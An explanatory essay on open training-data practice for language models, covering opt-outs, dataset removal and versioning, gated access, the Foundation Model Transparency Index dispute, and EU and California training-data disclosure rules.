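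Honoring opt-outs also does little damage to models partly because some of the opted-out content stays in the dataset. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 word pieces with the *New York Times* site. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, a drop of only about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished, so a newspaper's articles can enter a dataset even if it blocks crawlers from its own pages. Fan and colleagues think such copies help explain why losing news sites did so little damage.

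Some of the same researchers used this method for a full-scale model, Apertus. They took two existing web datasets and removed sites that had since blocked AI crawlers. *Apertus* (2025) reports that English lost more text than other languages.

### Removing a text after release

Suppose the builder removes the beekeeper's post and releases version 1.1. Models trained on version 1.0 keep whatever they learned from the post, and nobody can reproduce them exactly from version 1.1. Anyone who kept version 1.0 can reproduce them, but only by using a post its owner wants removed. The builder can take version 1.0 off its own page but can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

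Baack and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. They advise builders to offer a removal process from the start, document it well, and encourage users to switch to the newest version. They leave open how to limit the harm from old copies.

The conflict is small for most purposes. The paper's standard for a replicable dataset is "substantially similar", and a dataset with billions of documents can lose thousands of them and still meet it. An exact copy matters more for comparing models trained on identical data or tracing a behaviour to one text. A builder could keep a log of each deleted text's ID, removal date and reason, so that outsiders at least know what changed. But if a large publisher withdrew everything it owned, the new version might produce a noticeably different model, and the log would not make up for that.

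Some developers may not be allowed to keep the old version. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) explain in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* that developers who use the EU's general exception for text and data mining can't keep the data once the mining ends. These developers can't preserve their datasets for others to check.

EleutherAI and Pleias made different plans for their datasets after release. EleutherAI wanted researchers to use the same dataset for years, so that differences between models wouldn't come from differences in their data. At the time of the paper, it had no plans to change the Common Pile after publication. The case study doesn't mention a removal process, although the paper recommends having one from the start.

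Pleias wanted to release early and often, and hoped that a community like Wikipedia's would improve Common Corpus. When the paper appeared, that community didn't exist and a handful of people did most of the work.

EleutherAI's dataset now looks less final than planned. EleutherAI numbered the first release 0.1, and adding unrenewed books would require another release. Pleias expanded its collection after the first release. In June 2026 Drabczyk and Tarkowski described Pleias as a company building models on Common Corpus and did not mention a volunteer community. Frequent changes require good records, which *Dynaword* had found lacking.

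Numbered releases can combine the two approaches. Researchers can fairly compare models trained on the same release while the builder works on the next one. However, this does not remove old copies of a text that someone wants removed.

### Restricted access and terms of use

Baack and colleagues accept gated access for datasets whose subjects ask for it, meaning users have to apply or agree to conditions first. Unlike with anonymous downloads, the builder then knows who has a copy and can contact those users if someone withdraws.

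A data trust goes further by having a legal body manage contributors' rights and preferences collectively. The paper's example is a legal framework for the UK Choral AI Dataset, but Baack and colleagues give no evidence of how well it has worked.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe two arrangements with a similar aim. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project, negotiated common terms with a group of data providers called the Content Board. Each provider gets a share of revenue based on how much data it supplied and how much the project used. This attracted more providers, but GPT-NL charges for commercial use of its model, so it is less open than most of the other projects. Slovenia's National Library instead lets developers use its digitised collection if they give back the datasets they make from it, so that other researchers can use them. That agreement took two years to negotiate.

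Baack and colleagues advise builders to write terms of use only if they have a clear way to enforce them. They say the terms should be understandable to people who aren't lawyers and ideally consist of standard modules that software can read. They advise against restricting public domain works at all. EleutherAI and Pleias add no terms of their own.

The paper's only example of a framework for such terms is Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which forbid particular harmful uses. About 8,000 datasets on Hugging Face used one when the paper appeared. But RAIL licences don't meet the paper's own requirement that open data be usable for "any purpose", so a dataset under one can't be in Tier 3. Baack and colleagues don't mention this. RAIL licences suit gated datasets better, because the builder knows who the users are and has some chance of enforcing the rules.

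### Whether small teams can do this work

The best evidence on this comes from Drabczyk and Tarkowski's eight interviews with people from seven European projects. The sample is small, and the organisations behind the study campaign for easier reuse of data. Most of the projects are publicly funded consortia, so a team of two or three people would probably find the work harder.

Five of the seven projects rely on the EU's copyright exceptions. At least four of these respect opt-outs, including two that believe a research exception means they don't have to. Some teams check restriction notices by hand, because site owners word them in so many ways. One interviewee said that searching pages for written opt-outs would use a significant part of the project's computing budget. Interviewees also said they had rejected public collections whose metadata didn't make the copyright status clear. This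 supports the paper's advice on documentation, because if the original builder doesn't keep good records, every later user has to repeat the checks or give up on the data.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building models for European languages, has no budget to crawl the web. It uses other people's datasets and assumes they have been properly cleaned, although it did remove sites that had refused crawlers from some older data. One of its main sources, HPLT, cost €6 million to make and contains 50 terabytes of cleaned text in 200 languages. It is unclear whether the law allows HPLT to share this text, so other teams may have to repeat the work.

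The project closest to the paper's ideal is a non-profit repository of publications about climate change. Its software reads each site's robots.txt file and terms of use, looks for copyright claims in individual documents, flags risky material and records the legal decisions. But the project covers a narrow field and relies on the assumption that most of the environmental groups it collects from want their work to spread.

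A small team can probably keep records like these for a specialised collection. For web-scale data, the team depends on large suppliers such as Common Crawl, whose copyright information one interviewee considered too poor to rely on. EleutherAI has offered Common Crawl its work on identifying Creative Commons pages, so that Common Crawl can improve the metadata for everyone who uses its archive.

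## Skowron's policy case for disclosing training data

Companies are free to ignore everything that Baack and colleagues recommend about records and opt-outs. What governments should require of them is a separate question, which Skowron and EleutherAI had taken up in 2023. No single text contains the whole argument, but three texts together make roughly this case:

1. Outsiders can't hold an AI developer to account without information that they can check.
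2. For a language model, that means access to the model and its training data, or at least a full account of the data. Written assurances aren't enough.
3. The law should therefore require a basic account of the training data from everyone who puts a model on the market or into service, and keep the more expensive duties for a smaller group.
4. Governments should also make openness safer and cheaper, because developers who disclose their data take on legal risks and costs that secretive rivals avoid.

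Points 1 and 2 come from a critique that Skowron wrote with three co-authors. Point 3 comes from EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper signed by organisations, not individuals. Point 4 comes from Baack and colleagues, a group of 39 that includes Skowron.

The position paper gives a good example of what outsiders can do with open data. Lensa, an app that turns photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. It used Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on an open dataset from LAION, one of the paper's signatories, so a reporter could search the dataset and find images that encouraged this. Critics of closed models have to guess what the training data contains. For example, Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* mentions that the Washington Post analysed Google's C4 as a substitute for the data behind ChatGPT,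 which it couldn't see.

EleutherAI has similarly argued to the US government that open models let people examine training data for signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

### The dispute over Stanford's index

In October 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, and most LLMs count as one. The index team scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models.

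Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron objected later that month in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). They argue that transparency is useful only as a means to other things, such as accountability, and that the index team lost sight of this by adding up disclosures without asking what each was for. A gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries may be doing some good, they write, but it isn't being more transparent. In their view, the same is true of an AI company that publishes fifty pages about harms its model might cause.

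By their count, releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data earned only 3 of the 100 points. The index team had written back that releasing weights helps a developer on six questions, but OpenAI's GPT-4, whose weights are secret, got the point on five of them. That leaves one point that depends on releasing weights, and access to the data earns the other two. According to the version on EleutherAI's blog, an earlier draft overlooked the point for weights.

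The figure of 3 somewhat understates how much openness counted toward the score, since a developer who publishes a dataset can also easily answer questions about its size and sources. The critics say that a model whose makers concentrate on releasing data, weights and evaluation methods could score as low as 30. That is still a poor result for the projects that outsiders can study most thoroughly, given that GPT-4 scored 48.

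They call the result "pay-to-win". A large company can hire people to write a document for every question on the list, whether or not the documents are informative, but a volunteer project can't.

Their main example is BLOOM-Z, a model from BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. They rescored it at 85%, while no company had scored above 54% in the official results. They say the index team missed information in BLOOM-Z's own research paper, such as who owned the computers. The team also took off points for not listing prohibited uses, though the model's licence covers them, and for not reporting how many people the model affects, which nobody can know about a model that anyone may download.

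The critics disclose that they worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that did, so they were scoring their own or their institutions' work. Their total also depends on many small judgements. An earlier version of the critique, written by Lambert (2023) for the newsletter Interconnects, gives 87%. The individual errors are better evidence than either total because anyone can check them, for example by looking up whether the paper names the owner of the computers.

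For another group of questions, about storing and selling user data, the index team offered to award the points if a developer stated that it did neither. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might suspect. The offer seems fair for any single question, since a denial takes one sentence, but it's harder to defend when BLOOM-Z lost points on seven such questions.

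Lambert also writes that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's authors, privately acknowledged flaws in its method but still preferred to do something about transparency. Longpre later contributed to the Mozilla–EleutherAI paper.

### What the index measures now

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept only nine of the original questions unchanged in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They describe the index as a measure of companies, which critics said it had always been. They leave out non-profits and universities because those organisations have different practices, so the index no longer penalises projects like BLOOM-Z, but it doesn't credit them either. A developer who rents computers can now get the point for energy use by saying that it lacks the figure and naming who has it, which addresses another of the 2023 complaints.

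The weighting has changed less. Open weights earn one point, and outside access to the data earns another. A developer that publishes its data could earn four more points by stating the data's size, languages and subjects and by making the data replicable.

The 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the questions had become stricter. They scored lowest on the properties of their training data, averaging 15%, and eight of them got no points in that category. They averaged 31% on how they acquired the data, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that companies with open weights scored higher on average, but three of the best known, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in the bottom half.

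These results support the critics' complaint about total scores. AI21 Labs came third with 66 points and scored 92% on data acquisition, but it scored zero on data properties. A reader who saw only the total would not know that the company had withheld the size and composition of its dataset.

The evidence on "pay-to-win" is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and that scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies responded to their first marks. But Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily afford the paperwork, scored far below the much smaller AI21 Labs and Writer. Among companies, willingness seems to matter more than money. The results can't show how volunteer groups would fare, because the index excludes them.

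### A basic duty, with heavier ones for some

EleutherAI signed the EU position paper with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. Open Future (2023) published it on 26 July, in response to the European Parliament's proposed rules for foundation models in the AI Act. Parliament's draft would have applied the same duties to a group of volunteers as to OpenAI.

The signatories proposed two levels of requirements. Every foundation model put into service or on the market would need meaningful transparency, data governance, technical documentation and a risk assessment. The remaining requirements, including a quality management system and ten years of record-keeping, would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold. The EU's AI Office would set and review the threshold.

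They say meaningful transparency should cover "the provenance, composition, and processing steps associated with the training data". The 2025 paper's advice on records, replicable datasets and published code covers all three. Baack and colleagues also want people without technical training to be able to check whether a dataset contains their work.

The proposal would not cover "every foundation model", because the signatories also wanted the Act to say that putting a model in a public repository does not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. A researcher who only uploads a model would therefore have no duty to disclose anything. EleutherAI discloses its data anyway, but another uploader might not. The signatories are also inconsistent about outside experts. They object that Parliament's requirement to involve them could be costly, but they include the clause containing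 that requirement among the basic duties for everyone.

EleutherAI built its Pythia models so that researchers could study how a model changes during training, and it saved 154 partly trained versions, or checkpoints, of each. In its own post, EleutherAI says it feared that Parliament's draft would count every checkpoint as a separate model, with its own testing and paperwork, and it put the total at over 5,000. The position paper describes 16 Pythia models, which makes 2,464 checkpoints, so the higher figure presumably includes other variants. Testing and documenting either number of checkpoints would have ended the project.

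That objection is convincing against the rule as EleutherAI read it, but not against disclosure itself. All of a model's checkpoints learn from the same data in the same order, so one description of the data would cover them all. EleutherAI also promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish what this cost.

### What the 2025 paper asks of governments

Baack and colleagues don't ask for a general duty to disclose training data. Most of their requests would make open datasets easier to build.

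| Request | Intended effect | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A "safe harbor" for licensing errors | Builders could correct a mistake before facing legal consequences | How long they would have, and how the protection would work |
| Certified public domain records | Libraries or the EU would confirm which works are free to use | Who would be liable for a wrong certificate |
| Timed release of data | Certain institutions or companies would have to publish data under an open licence after a set period | Which ones, and after how long |
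| Public funding | Open datasets could survive without sales | How much, and for how long |
| Openness rules for certain uses, or public bodies using only open LLMs | Open models would have guaranteed customers | How open a model must be |

Certified records would most directly address the problems earlier projects had. A public body could match the old copyright registers once for everyone, instead of leaving the work to each builder.

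The safe harbour would have helped too, but it needs a narrow definition. It should cover errors, such as a builder misreading a renewal record, but not a company knowingly copying millions of copyrighted books, even though the company would have every reason to call that an error.

The procurement rule would have the greatest drawbacks for the public bodies using it. If "open" means only open weights, they could choose from many strong models, including ones from companies that disclose very little about their data. If it also means open data, they would have far fewer choices. If the data must be openly licensed too, only models like Comma would qualify, and these are far from the best available. Baack and colleagues do not estimate what public services would lose. A rule that started with uses where outsiders most need to inspect the data, such as decisions about benefits, would be easier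 to justify than one covering every office assistant.

### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

The final AI Act sets two levels of duties, much as the signatories wanted. Developers of all general-purpose models (roughly what the signatories called foundation models) must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and developers of the models that pose the greatest risks have further duties. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation rules but not from the summary. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

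California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). AB 2013 and the EU law both require much less than Baack and colleagues ask of people who build open datasets. The EU column describes the template that the Commission published in July 2025.

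| | Baack and colleagues | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Address, date and permission for each text | Names of the main public datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains | How the developer acquired the data |
| Composition | The dataset itself, or enough detail to rebuild it | Broad types of content and approximate size | Types of data, and whether they include copyrighted, private or synthetic material |
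| Processing | Code, with a reason for each step | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Any cleaning, filtering or manipulation |

A law can't reasonably require everything in the first column from every company, since much of it assumes the builder is free to publish the texts. But the California summaries so far don't meet even a modest standard. Orr describes OpenAI's as listing publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A novelist can't learn from this list whether OpenAI used her books. The summary gives the kinds of source but not their provenance, so it would fail the signatories' 2023 test.

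The EU template should produce more useful answers, because a newspaper can at least check a list of web domains to see whether its site was a major source. The list won't help the novelist much if her books came from a site with a meaningless name, or if her work was a small part of a large dataset.

### Trade secrets

xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged the California law in federal court. It argues that the required summary would expose its trade secrets, which it says the Fifth Amendment protects, and that making it publish one at all breaches its First Amendment right to free speech. The court ruled against it in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

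The commercial argument against disclosure has some merit. Choosing sources and deciding how often to repeat each one takes skill and computing time, as the Common Pile team found, and a rival could copy a published recipe without doing that work. IBM got full marks for both data acquisition and data properties, so a company can disclose this information and still sell models to businesses. But IBM estimates that its model cost $10 million to build, so its example doesn't show what a company that spends far more to stay ahead would lose.

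Lambert and colleagues criticize the index team for accepting commercial secrecy instead of challenging it, but they don't say how much secrecy, if any, is legitimate. Two measures short of full, immediate disclosure would protect most of what a company has a good reason to hide. One is delay, as in the request for timed release, because last year's recipe is worth less to a rival. The other is a search tool like the one BigScience built for BLOOM's training data, which shows short extracts and hides sensitive details. A writer could use such a tool to look for her own work without the company revealing its whole dataset or the proportions of its sources.

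These measures conflict more with xAI's position than with the general worry about competitors. A summary with no more detail than OpenAI's gives competitors almost nothing to copy.

### The lawsuits that disclosure invites

A more practical reason for companies to say little is that copyright owners can use their disclosures in court. Hugging Face traces how Google and Meta came to disclose less. In 2019, Google published everything needed to rebuild the training data for T5. In 2022, it gave only general documentation for the data behind its first PaLM model, and in 2023 it described the data for PaLM 2 in a single sentence. Meta described the data for its first LLaMA model in detail, including Books3, a collection of books. After Books3 came up in a copyright lawsuit, Meta provided only one paragraph about the data for Llama 2 and a page of safety and bias analysis.

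The timing suggests that the lawsuit caused the change but doesn't prove it. Competition was growing over the same period, and Google's retreat began before most of the lawsuits. Wan and colleagues also say that litigation discourages disclosure, but they point out that it can't explain the large differences between companies that face similar incentives. Still, the sums are large enough to worry any legal department. Anthropic settled one case brought by authors for $1.5 billion.

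For copyright owners, this effect is partly the purpose of disclosure, because a company's summary can help them prove that the company used their books unlawfully. The objection is stronger where the law is unclear. A non-profit that publishes its sources can face an expensive case even if it would eventually win, while a company that publishes nothing is harder to sue. Baack and colleagues say that the threat of litigation has made public-interest developers more secretive too.

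A legal duty to disclose removes part of that disadvantage, because the secretive company has to disclose too. It also gives companies a strong reason to disclose as vaguely as the law allows, as the first California summaries appear to do. The safe harbour wouldn't change this for most large companies, since it would cover mistakes about licences and they mostly didn't rely on licences. Settling when training on copyrighted text is lawful would help. Developers could also switch to openly licensed data such as the Common Pile, but so far this means accepting a weaker model.

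### Contents without reasons

Orr thinks even detailed lists of contents would be inadequate, because a list shows what is in a dataset but not why the builders included it, which gives people little basis for challenging those choices. For example, nobody outside the large companies knows how their crawlers select pages. Research on crawlers suggests that the selection can favour older, well-connected, English-language institutional sites, but a list of the resulting domains would look like a neutral description of the web.

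This is a good objection to the EU and California rules but a much weaker one to the 2025 paper, in which Baack and colleagues already ask builders to explain why they chose each source and applied each filter. They also ask builders to say what they mean by "high-quality" data, because the term has no fixed definition and a filter based on it reflects someone's values.

Orr also points out that builders make many decisions by trial and error, then write them up as an orderly plan, which hides the alternatives they could have chosen. The paper doesn't fully address this problem, but a list of rejected sources would help. For example, the Common Pile's builders explained why they left out YouTube-Commons and several wikis, so readers can disagree with decisions that the finished dataset wouldn't reveal.

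Requiring companies to give reasons would bring back the problem that Lambert and colleagues saw in the index, because a rich company can easily pay someone to write plausible ones. Reasons are much more valuable when outsiders also have the data and the code. If a company says that a filter removes only spam, someone with the unfiltered text can run the filter and see what else it removes. Outsiders couldn't check reasons added to OpenAI's summary this way, because the summary doesn't give them the data or the code.
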